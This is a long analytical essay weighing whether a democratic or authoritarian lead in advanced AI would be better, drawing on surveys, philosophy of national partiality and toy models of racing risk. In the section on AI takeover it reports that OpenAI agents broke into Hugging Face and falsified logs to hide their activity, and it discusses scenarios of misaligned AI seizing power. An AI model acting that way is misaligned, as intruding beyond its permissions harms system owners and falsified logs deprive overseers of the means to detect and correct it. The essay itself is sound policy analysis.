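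In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate on AI safety in good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with tighter export controls. He may be right about Beijing, but Trump does not seem to want binding limits either. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is easy for him to say and which his party would want anyway.

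### Who was ahead

American companies had the most capable agents and were likely to run into these problems first, so it would be unfair to conclude from the number of incidents that the American system is more dangerous. It would also be unfair to give American companies all the credit for pausing, because Chinese companies may not yet have had a model that gave them as much reason to pause.

If the eight-month gap that NIST's testers estimated in May still holds, Chinese laboratories will have agents like those that attacked Hugging Face by about March 2027. How the laboratories handle such agents will be a better test, although they will have the advantage of having read the American reports. Shih's argument would look stronger if the party then stopped a profitable model because its developers could not control it, and weaker if a laboratory published the weights of such a model anyway.

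To prevent a disaster, a government has to learn about the danger in time and then act on it, so a better-informed government will not necessarily prevent more disasters. Suppose, using invented figures, that American officials would hear about 80 per cent of serious dangers but act on only 30 per cent of those, while China's leaders would hear about 40 per cent and act on 60 per cent of those. Each government would then stop 24 per cent of the dangers.

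The United States is probably better at discovering AI dangers. The evidence that China would act more decisively comes mostly from epidemics, and its government has not yet had to give up a strategically important AI model for the sake of safety. So the record gives some reason to prefer an American lead on safety grounds, but not a strong one, because American companies have so far decided for themselves whether to act on the dangers they disclosed.

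## Surveys of values and trust, and the charge of national bias

Most arguments for keeping democracies ahead in AI come from Americans, who usually have the United States in mind. Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", according to Transformer. Critics suspect that people who argue this way are favouring their own country and presenting it as support for democracy. They say the comparison would look much less obvious to these people if they had grown up in Kenya or Indonesia.

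The charge is a good reason to ask whether the case for a democratic lead would persuade anyone who doesn't share its defenders' loyalties.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says it would be better if America won might mean that Americans would be safer and richer. They might mean that American values are better than Chinese ones, judged by American values. Or they might mean that the world as a whole would be better off, counting a Chinese or Nigerian life as much as an American one.

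American interests could easily benefit while the rest of the world did no better. The claim about values is close to trivial, because most people's values come out best when judged by those same values. A loyal party member in Beijing could make the same claim about his own. Only the impartial claim is about the difference between the regimes.

Americans may find these claims especially hard to separate. McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* includes a shared commitment to certain political institutions among the ties that can bind a nation. Where this tie is important, loyalty to the country and loyalty to democracy can feel like the same thing. OpenAI combined the two when it told the White House that it wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail.

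### What loyalty to a country can justify

National partiality means giving more weight to one's own country's interests or way of life than an impartial view would. Most people think parents may favour their own children, but philosophers disagree about whether citizens may favour one another in a similar way.

Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, argues that special duties to compatriots are only a way of dividing up duties we owe to everyone. Similarly, a beach hires a lifeguard so that somebody is clearly responsible for its swimmers, not because they matter more than swimmers on the next beach. On this view, general duties can override the special ones.

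Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, sees more justification for favouring compatriots. He thinks people who have done good together, as Canadians did by building their public health service, have some reason to favour one another. But this reason is weaker among compatriots than within a family, because compatriots interact much less.

Miller (2005) also defends some partiality towards compatriots, but argues that a government may not violate foreigners' basic rights even if this would bring its own citizens large benefits. Under this view, an American government could spend its first profits from AI on American hospitals, but could not use AI to cripple another country's power grid to make Americans a little safer.

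Others are stricter about national partiality. *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice* (Miklós, 2009) argues that nobody has shown how the goods a political community produces could outweigh the claims of outsiders. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (Davis) accepts partiality between compatriots but argues that it applies only in certain settings or to certain goods, so its defenders need not extend it to war. Gadomski, Beaton and colleagues (2021) conclude that countries went beyond acceptable partiality when they hoarded vaccines during a pandemic. Keeping the benefits of advanced AI from other countries that urgently needed them would be fairly similar.

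So an American may be entitled to hope that America wins, and to work for it, as long as this doesn't wrong foreigners. But "it is my country" can't support the impartial claim, which needs reasons that a Kenyan could accept as well as an American.

There are three simple ways to check whether an argument offers such reasons. One is to judge the two futures as a citizen of a third country would. Another is to judge them without knowing one's own nationality. The third is to ask whether the verdict would stay the same if the democracy were the rival.

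### Judging as a citizen of a third country

Surveys offer some help here because they record what people outside both countries think. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025)). In 2026 it put the same questions to 12 other countries, most of them middle-income (Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026)). These are the shares who trusted each power in the median country:

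| | 2025, 25 countries | 2026, 12 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

In Pew's 2025 survey, people in most countries favoured democratic powers over China, as defenders of democracy would expect, though they trusted the European Union far more than the United States. But in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, whereas only 7 per cent of Japanese trusted it. Pew surveyed different countries in 2026, so although the results look like a complete reversal, they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Five of the 12 places in the 2026 survey trusted China most, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Malaysia. Only the Philippines trusted the United States most.

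The answers may be weak evidence about AI regulation. In Peru, 57 per cent of people who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those who didn't. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people who liked the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12 per cent of the rest. Few respondents can have studied either country's AI laws, so most were probably reporting their general opinion of the country.

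Those general opinions have shifted against the United States. Pew surveyed 36 countries between February and May 2026 and found that people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of them, and the United States more favourably in only six (Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026)). In Canada, favourable views of the United States fell from 57 per cent in 2023 to 33 per cent, while favourable views of China rose from 14 to 44 per cent. Some of this may be temporary. The United States and Israel attacked Iran while Pew was conducting its interviews (Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026)).

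Opinion also depends on whom pollsters ask and what they ask about. In a 2026 survey of Southeast Asian opinion leaders, conducted annually, 52 per cent said the region should choose China if it had to take sides and 48 per cent said the United States, nearly the reverse of the year before (The Star, *Asean survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner*, 2026). Yet more of them worried about China's growing influence than welcomed it (Fulcrum, *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*). In a June poll of more than 18,000 people, majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead in AI, but China still trailed the United States on trust (Constantin, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, 2026).

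These opinions should not count for much as evidence of how each government treats its own people. In Mexico, 35 per cent said China respects its people's freedoms and only 20 per cent said the same of the United States, although the United States scores far higher on nearly every measure of political freedom. The Mexican respondents may have been thinking of how the United States treats migrants.

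Foreigners know more about how the United States and China treat foreigners. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 per cent said the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, and 45 per cent said this of China. Defenders of the United States can fairly reply that China has had less power to interfere. For example, people might have called the United States harmless in 1895, when it had a small army and no overseas empire, but three years later it took the Philippines from Spain.

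People in several countries near China or the United States view the more distant power more favourably. Canadians and Mexicans favour China, while Indians, Japanese, Filipinos and South Koreans favour the United States. This is only a tendency, since Pakistanis view neighbouring China favourably. But if people are warier of the power that can more easily hurt them, the surveys may be a poor guide to how they would view a country that won the AI race and could hurt people anywhere.

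A Kenyan could therefore accept that Americans have more freedom than the Chinese and still not know which winner would be better for Kenya. She might fear that a Chinese winner would sell her government surveillance tools, or that an American one would bomb a neighbouring country. Most Kenyans might also prefer a third option. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI, more than trusted any of the three powers, so Americans are not alone in favouring their own country.

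### Judging without knowing your nationality

The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in that society. In a similar exercise, a person who did not know their nationality would have about a 4 per cent chance of being American, 17 per cent of being Chinese and 79 per cent of being neither, based on current populations.

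Suppose we score life under each winner from 0 to 100. An American winner gives its own citizens 90, a Chinese winner gives its own citizens 60, and each gives foreigners 50. The expected scores are then

American winner: 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 50 = 51.6

Chinese winner: 0.17 × 60 + 0.83 × 50 = 51.7

The figures are invented, but they show how little good treatment at home can matter from behind this veil. The American winner treats its citizens far better, yet the scores are nearly equal because it has so few of them. If it treated foreigners five points better, its score would rise to 56.4. So the strongest impartial argument for an American winner would be evidence that it would treat foreigners better, and that evidence is weak.

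This calculation uses averages, but Rawls thought people behind the veil would pay most attention to the worst position they might end up in. A cautious person might think less about the typical Chinese citizen than about a Uyghur in a camp, and would give great weight to how rarely full democracies murder their own citizens in large numbers, which is almost never. But the worst position could also be that of a foreigner whose country resisted the winner, and democracies have treated enemy civilians no better than autocracies have.

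The calculation also assumes that the winning country would keep treating the people it ruled abroad as foreigners. A democracy that ruled much of the world could give everyone there a vote, which would make it far better than these scores indicate, but there is little precedent for this. The United States governed the Philippines for most of the period from 1898 to 1946 without letting Filipinos vote in US elections.

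### If the democracy were the rival

Suppose China became a liberal democracy, the United States stopped holding free elections, and Chinese AI laboratories were about to overtake American ones. Anyone who cares mainly about democracy should then want China to win. An American who still wanted the United States to win would have some other reason, which may be a decent one but wouldn't give a foreigner grounds to want the same.

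Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and has elected its presidents since 1996, so a defender of democracy can object to the Communist Party without objecting to anything essentially Chinese.

Some advocates clearly fail the test. In a post that Transformer quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", which includes democracies such as Canada and Germany. Amodei does much better, since he puts democracies with strong AI second on his list of threats and wants a coalition of democracies to lead. To pass completely, he would have to accept that his own country might stop qualifying for that coalition.

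Americans faced a milder version of this test in the 1980s, when Japanese companies overtook American chipmakers. Japan was a democracy and an ally, but in 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics. In a 1989 Business Week poll, about two-thirds of Americans called Japan's economy a greater threat to their country's future than the Soviet military. But the US government never tried to cut Japan off from advanced technology, so Japan's democracy or its alliance with America did make some difference.

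Today's polls can't separate distrust of authoritarian rule from national bias. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, and 72 per cent answered 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025)). People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried, and RAND infers that the worry comes from broader competition with China. But people could also have good reasons to fear the Communist Party without knowing much about AI. Asking the same people how concerned they would be if a foreign democracy such as India or Germany led would be more revealing.

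Americans may also care less about leading in AI than politicians suggest. In June 2026, 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in developing AI, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

America's own democratic backsliding is a partial reversal in real life. People who support an American lead because America is democratic should have become somewhat less sure of it, and many foreigners have. In Sweden, the share who think the American government respects its people's freedoms fell from 61 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2026.

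### What Chinese and Americans say they value

The claim about values might still support the impartial claim if the winner spread its people's values and one people's values were better for everyone than the other's. The World Values Survey, which asks similar questions in dozens of countries, interviewed Americans in 2017 and Chinese people in 2018. About 93 per cent of Chinese respondents said security mattered more than freedom, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of American respondents. Roughly seven in ten Americans said they trusted people of other nationalities at least somewhat, compared with fewer than one in five Chinese respondents.

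The answer about other nationalities might matter a good deal to foreigners, but it could reflect unfamiliarity rather than hostility, since only about one in a thousand people in China was born abroad. Chinese respondents were also much more likely than American respondents to say that most people can be trusted.

People in China may not say what they think, especially about politics. Researchers try to get around this with list experiments. They show one group three harmless statements and ask each person how many are true of them, but not which. Another group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the party, and is asked the same question. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own view.

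Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported such experiments in *The China Quarterly* in 2024. More than 90 per cent of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in the list experiments. In 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that direct questions overstated confidence in the regime by about 25 percentage points. Long lists can make careless people undercount, which would exaggerate the gap, while frightened people may hide their views even in a list. Whichever error is larger, approval ratings are not a sound basis for inferring the party's values or assuming that nearly everyone in China shares them.

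In their work on fanaticism, Althaus and his co-authors asked people in several countries whether hell should exist and whether they would create a system that made people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently favoured eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. This surprised readers who associated belief in hell with the West, since most Chinese people are not religious.

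One reader pointed to a supplementary table that seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 per cent of all people deserved such pain. Althaus replied that the table covered all 2,980 participants, including people who had failed attention checks or admitted answering dishonestly. Among the roughly 1,000 who passed, the figure fell from 58 to 10 per cent. The reader argued that such a large fall suggested the Chinese participants had been less careful than the others, so even the filtered answers might be less reliable.

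Clare Harris, who analysed the data, pointed out that random clicking would rarely produce a consistent answer. To be counted in the main measure, a person had to agree that hell should exist, choose "forever" from 11 possible durations and say that at least 1 per cent of people deserved it. The results also changed little when she put the careless respondents back in. Her argument works well against random clicking, but less well against the concern that some people always chose the last option, which was "forever".

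The gap between the countries is small and uncertain. With about 200 usable answers from each, chance alone would produce a gap of five or six points about one time in ten. The level of support is more disturbing than the gap, because a winner in either country would have millions of citizens who favoured endless torture for somebody.

### Would the public's values reach the AI?

Surveys of public opinion matter here only if that opinion affects what the AI does. In China the Communist Party decides which values models must uphold, so the public has little direct influence. It may have some indirect influence, because officials grew up in the same society and occasionally give way to public anger.

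Americans have more ways to influence whoever wins the AI race, through elections, lawsuits and what they buy, but no election has yet decided which values a leading model should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, and the company still wrote the rules for the models it sold.

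If a small group controlled the AI, that group's values would matter more than any national average. The founders of an American AI lab are no more typical of Americans than the Communist Party's leaders are of Chinese people. Comparing public values is therefore most useful for a slow transition in which voters keep control, and much less useful for the sudden one that Amodei fears.

### Who gains from the race story

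Commercial interest is another possible source of bias, since many American companies have profited, or hope to profit, from the idea of a race with China. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer reports that one official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind China.

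The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, including in an argument for loosening copyright limits on training data.

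Companies use the goal of an American victory in AI to support opposite policies. Anthropic says America will win by keeping advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia says it will win by sharing its technology with the world. Both may be sincere, but the same goal can justify either selling chips or banning their sale, so it supports each policy less than the companies imply.

The race may also be partly imaginary. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. That would weaken the case for hurrying, but it isn't evidence of how an authoritarian government would use advanced AI.

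A biased speaker can still be right. If a company would call a Chinese victory a disaster whether or not it believed this, its saying so isn't evidence either way. But the company may also offer reasons, such as the camps in Xinjiang or the absence of courts that can overrule the party, and the strength of those reasons doesn't depend on who gives them. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, such as Amodei's warning that democracies and AI companies could abuse AI too.

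Critics of the race story have interests of their own. The Chinese government and Nvidia would both like America to relax its chip controls. Transformer acknowledges that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, although the article criticises a story that Anthropic helps to spread.

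## Estimates of how much long-run value is at stake

Someone who prefers a democratic AI winner for reasons other than national loyalty still needs to know how strongly to prefer it. Accepting much extra risk of war or misaligned AI to avoid an authoritarian future would be foolish if that future would be nearly as good as a democratic one, but a government could justify taking large risks if it would be only a tenth as good. Nobody has measured this gap, and estimates of its size vary widely.

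### A contented future that misses most of its value

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) is the most direct attempt at an estimate. OscarD, a non-American who works on international AI governance, imagines that the CCP controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He tentatively expects the average person to live fairly well, because a party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, and AI might help central planners avoid another Great Leap Forward. He also argues that today's persecution of minorities, though deeply tragic, would affect only a tiny share of the trillions of people who might live later.

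The prediction about speech is doubtful. OscarD admits that dictatorships have rarely relaxed once they were secure, and neither Stalin nor Mao grew gentler as his power grew. The argument about minorities also relies on the party having assimilated most of them, perhaps brutally, so it works only for someone who doesn't mind how that future came about.

OscarD still prefers an American lead, because he thinks a CCP-led future would miss most of the value it could have had. Concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals has grown in recent centuries, and he thinks most of this change began in the West and that a liberal society would be more likely to make the next moral discovery of this kind. He is fairly confident about the direction but "quite uncertain how large this effect is".

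His evidence for this is weak. For example, he cites a ranking in which Chinese people gave 0.03 per cent of national income to charity and Americans 1.44 per cent, though he gives it little weight. A commenter, Joseph Chu, replied that many people in China expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere. Chu also said that Mohism, an ancient Chinese school of philosophy, closely resembles utilitarianism.

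Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and ethics, was less convinced that the West is the safer choice. He pointed out that some of the worst moral ideas, such as eternal punishment for wrong beliefs, are also more prominent there. (The survey by Althaus and his co-authors later found slightly more support for eternal punishment in China.) Dai also doubted that Western government would survive AGI. He thought Western subcultures might break away into self-sufficient colonies with enormous computing power and their own rules, which he found "very scary". He thought he might slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future to a Western-dominated one, but considered both incredibly risky.

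Chu and a commenter in the 2025 forum discussion thought a communist party might share the wealth from AI more equally. OscarD was more confident that the United States would look after people whose work it no longer needed.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay from June 2026, concludes that a Chinese victory would not be much worse. Its author, a citizen of an American ally, would probably still choose the United States, but expects American AI to entrench an oligarchy because the country already shares its wealth so unequally. According to OscarD, the blogger Scott Alexander has also argued that it should matter little whether a company, the US government or the CCP controls the AI transition.

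None of these writers gives a figure for the gap. OscarD's view is consistent with an authoritarian future worth a tenth as much as a democratic one, or less, while the 2026 essay is consistent with one worth nine-tenths as much. The writers broadly agree about what China and the United States are like today. Most of the difference comes from how much better they think a democratic future could become.

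### Why a pleasant future may fall far short

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes between raising the chance that humanity survives this century without going extinct or permanently losing control, and improving the future if it does survive. He suggests that survival may be about 80 per cent likely, but that a surviving civilisation might achieve only 10 per cent of what it could.

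With these figures, making survival certain would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would also add 2 per cent, so if democratic control made surviving futures even that much better, it could matter as much as eliminating the risk to survival.

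Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely in peace, with little animal suffering. Most people would probably refuse to risk extinction for something better than that.

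They argue that even this world might miss most of the possible value. It might be tiny compared with a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Its people might own digital minds that deserved rights, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. Most of them could be satisfied and never notice the mistake.

To show how a few mistakes could ruin a good future, Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. The result depends heavily on the number of factors. The average is 0.25 with two factors and about 0.001 with ten. The model excludes futures worse than extinction, because none of the factors can be negative.

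A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow, since our own world without its pain might be worth that little.

### Would a democracy get closer to the best future?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether people would reach such a narrow target. MacAskill once thought the future would achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential if humanity survived. He later raised this to nearly 10 per cent and then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. This estimate covers all surviving futures, so it does not show how much democratic and authoritarian ones differ. If democratic futures averaged 10 per cent, authoritarian futures would be worth a tenth as much if they averaged 1 per cent, and nine-tenths as much if they averaged 9 per cent.

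Forethought considers it unlikely that everyone who thought carefully enough would come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. People who start with different values may end up further apart after more reflection. If they did all reach the right view, even a world dictator might create an excellent future with good AI advice, but he may want only advice on how to get what he already wants.

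Forethought places more hope in bargaining. If most people want a happy society in our own galaxy and a small minority cares about filling distant galaxies with flourishing lives, each group could let the other have what it wants most. This only works if someone with the right values has something to bargain with, so Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would end up with the right values after reflection and act on them. Then about 330,000 of 330 million Americans would do so. If the seven members of China's Politburo Standing Committee were a random sample, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 0.7 per cent. The chance is the same for the seven founders of Anthropic, so democracy has this advantage only if many people keep a share of the power.

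Voting may not protect minorities with unusual values either. Forethought notes that a majority could ban things that a minority values very highly, even if the majority would lose little by allowing them. A constitution that protected minorities and let them trade would do better than simple majority rule.

Forethought also weakens OscarD's argument from moral progress. People raised with modern Western values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. If China had industrialised first, most people might now hold less individualistic values and see their spread as progress too. The spread of liberal values is therefore poor evidence that a liberal society would keep getting closer to the truth, though this doesn't show that those values are wrong.

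### How long the difference would last

A winner might not keep the same form of government forever. The commenter titotal objected that OscarD treated the CCP's values as fixed, when the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in a century. OscarD replied that leaders could use superintelligence to keep their values from changing.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let D be the difference in value between a decade of liberal rule and a decade of authoritarian rule. Let b be the chance per decade that a democratic winner turns authoritarian, and l the chance that an authoritarian winner liberalises. After t decades, the expected difference that the original winner makes is

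D × (1 − b − l)^t

Suppose that each decade a liberal government has a 2 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian (b) and an authoritarian government has a 5 per cent chance of becoming liberal (l). After one decade, the chance of liberal rule is 98 per cent if the democracy won and 5 per cent if the authoritarian state won, a gap of 93 percentage points. After two decades the chances are about 96 and 10 per cent. The gap falls to 48 points after a century and about 3 points after five centuries. If D is the difference in value between a decade of liberal rule and a decade of authoritarian rule, the total over all future decades is D / (b + l), or about 14 times D, however long civilisation lasts.

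These rates are assumptions. At the faster rates estimated earlier from V-Dem's data, only about 3 per cent of the difference would remain after a century.

If AI made either government permanent after 20 years, the decay would stop and 86 per cent of the original difference would last. Over a million years, this would add up to about 86,000 decades' worth of the original difference, compared with 14 without lock-in. Even a 1 per cent chance of lock-in each decade would eventually make about 13 per cent of the original difference permanent, on average. With a 10 per cent chance, it would be about 61 per cent.

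Forethought lists several technologies that could have lasting effects, including AI-enforced institutions, immortal people and the settlement of space. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, which would leave about two-thirds unsettled in 2100. He expects most of that third to come from causes other than extinction or AI taking power.

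AI might also protect dictators without protecting democracies. If l fell to zero and b stayed at 2 per cent, 82 per cent of the difference would remain after a century. The difference would eventually shrink towards zero, but only because democracies would keep failing and never recover.

### When racing would be worth the risk

In an example with invented figures, racing to build AI raises the democratic side's chance of winning from 70 to 90 per cent but makes a catastrophe more likely. Without racing, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. A democratic future has a value of 1, a catastrophe 0, and an authoritarian future *a*.

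If a is 0.6, not racing is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 0.792. Racing is worth the new chance of survival multiplied by (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 0.96. The two are equal when survival is 82.5 per cent, so racing pays only if it lowers survival by less than 7.5 percentage points. In general, the largest acceptable fall in survival is

0.9 × 0.2 × (1 − a) / (0.9 + 0.1 × a)

| Value of an authoritarian future (a) | Largest acceptable fall in survival |
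|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 0.6 | 7.5 points |
| 0.1 | 17.8 points |
| 0 (no better than extinction) | 20 points |
| −1 (as bad as a democratic future is good) | 45 points |

People who agree completely about the technical risks might still disagree about policy because they differ on how good an authoritarian future would be. Someone who thinks it would be almost as good as a democratic one should refuse to race if doing so would raise the risk of catastrophe by even one percentage point, while someone who thinks it would be a tenth as good could accept a much more dangerous race.

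The acceptable fall also depends on how much racing changes the odds. If racing raised the democratic side's chance only from 70 to 75 per cent, the acceptable fall at a = 0.6 would be 2 points instead of 7.5.

How long authoritarian rule lasts can matter more than how bad it is. If such rule is only a tenth as good as democratic rule, but governments keep changing at the rates of 2 and 5 per cent per decade, then a future that starts with an authoritarian winner would be worth about 98 per cent as much over 10,000 years as one that starts with a democratic winner. The acceptable fall in the chance of survival would then be only about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 17.8 under immediate and permanent lock-in. So the case for taking large risks to stop an authoritarian winner needs strong evidence of lock-in as well as evidence of repression.

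A larger American lead might instead make survival more likely. OscarD argues that a three-month pause for safety work would be easier with a one-year lead than with a one-month lead. If American developers used their lead this way, there would be no trade-off, and the calculation would favour a larger lead. OscarD doubts whether they would.

### If an AI system took control

The calculation assigns zero value to all catastrophes, including one in which misaligned AI takes power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, questions this. He leans towards thinking that AI rule would be less bad than rule by a person or small group who had used AI to take over the world, though he calls his work a rough research note.

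Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers can monitor an AI closely and reward it for kindness. He adds that someone willing to seize the world is likely to be worse than the average person, and might torture people out of sadism or revenge. An AI that had acquired strange aims would have no such motive. He also expects any AI able to take over to be too competent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might.

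He gives several reasons for doubt. An AI that seized power would have escaped its developers' control, so their attempt to give it good values may have failed too. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, which could produce a system that used the future for something people would find worthless. A human dictator, by contrast, might behave better once he was safe and rich.

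Davidson's argument is harder to accept now than when he made it in January 2025, because it relied partly on how pleasant AI systems seemed at the time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to hide their activity, which suggests that polite conversation is a poor guide to how AI systems act when pursuing a goal. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human rule was probably better on average.

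If Davidson is partly right, the case for racing is stronger. Suppose AI rule were worth 0.3 instead of 0, every catastrophe led to AI rule, and an authoritarian future were worth 0.6. The acceptable fall in the chance of survival would then rise from 7.5 to about 11 percentage points. But Davidson is not comparing China with the United States. An American president or company founder who seized the world would be the kind of person he fears, so his argument is also a reason to prevent a small group from taking control of a democratic project.

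### How the answer depends on moral views

People who care only about welfare may find the difference fairly small. Arepo, another commenter on OscarD's essay, compared life satisfaction scores from the World Happiness Report: 5.9 out of 10 for China and 6.7 for Taiwan. If these scores were the values of the two futures, the Chinese future would be worth 0.89 of the Taiwanese one, and the acceptable fall in survival would be about 2 points. This estimate is very crude, because Taiwan is also much richer and a score of zero does not mean a life is no better than not existing. It is also weak evidence about a future with superintelligence, in which either government could make people far happier than anyone is today.

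As OscarD acknowledges, the gap grows if political freedom is valuable in itself. Suppose half of a society's value comes from welfare and half from self-government. An authoritarian future with 90 per cent of the welfare but no self-government would then be worth 0.45, and the acceptable fall would be about 10 points.

That assumes the democratic winner lets everyone govern themselves. If only its own citizens had a say, and they were 4 per cent of the world's people, the democratic future would be worth 0.52 on the same scale. The authoritarian future would then be worth about 87 per cent as much, and the acceptable fall would be about 2.5 points. So most of what a defender of self-government hopes to gain from a democratic victory depends on whether the winner gives foreigners a say.

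Some people see rights as limits on what a government may do, rather than as goods to add up. They could agree that an authoritarian future would be terrible and still hold that no government may risk everyone's lives to prevent it.

If value levels off once a large population is living well, authoritarian and democratic futures might both get close to the maximum, and the difference between them could be small. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most views of this kind, getting close to the maximum is harder than it looks. Some of these views count good and bad things separately, so more happiness cannot make up for even a small amount of serious wrongdoing. On such a view, a few permanent prison camps could spoil an otherwise wonderful authoritarian future, and permanent factory farms could just as easily spoil a democratic one.

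If value instead keeps growing in proportion to the resources used well, nearly all of it lies in distant galaxies. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society in the Milky Way alone would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The difference between democratic and authoritarian control would then depend much less on freedom of speech in Beijing or Washington than on who decided how to use the other galaxies. A democracy that let minorities bargain could be many times better than a dictatorship. But if neither used those galaxies well, both would achieve almost none of the possible value, and the ratio between them could be almost anything.

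People who fear futures worse than extinction may have the strongest reason to oppose an authoritarian winning control of advanced AI. A sadist with permanent power could cause enormous suffering, and the table shows how much risk it might be worth taking to avoid a future of negative value. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count roughly four to ten times as much as happiness, which would make such futures even worse.

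However, a free and varied future could also contain terrible places. Another commenter on OscarD's essay, Elias Au-Yeung, expects outcomes to vary more if the United States leads, which might make the worst ones more likely. Forethought adds that groups with different values could threaten to do what the others hated most, and sometimes carry out their threats. Suppose a democratic future had a 95 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −7. On average it would be worth 0.6, the same as an authoritarian future certain to be worth 0.6.

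Someone unsure which moral view is right has to compare how much is at stake under each view, not just average their answers. Suppose they give equal weight to a view on which an authoritarian future is worth 0.95 and another on which it is worth 0.1. If a democratic future matters equally under both views, the acceptable fall in the chance of survival is about 9 percentage points. If it matters a hundred times more under the second view, because that view counts the value in other galaxies, the acceptable fall is 17.6 points, almost the same as under the second view alone. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare importance between moral theories, so two people with the same doubts and the same facts could reach very different conclusions about racing.
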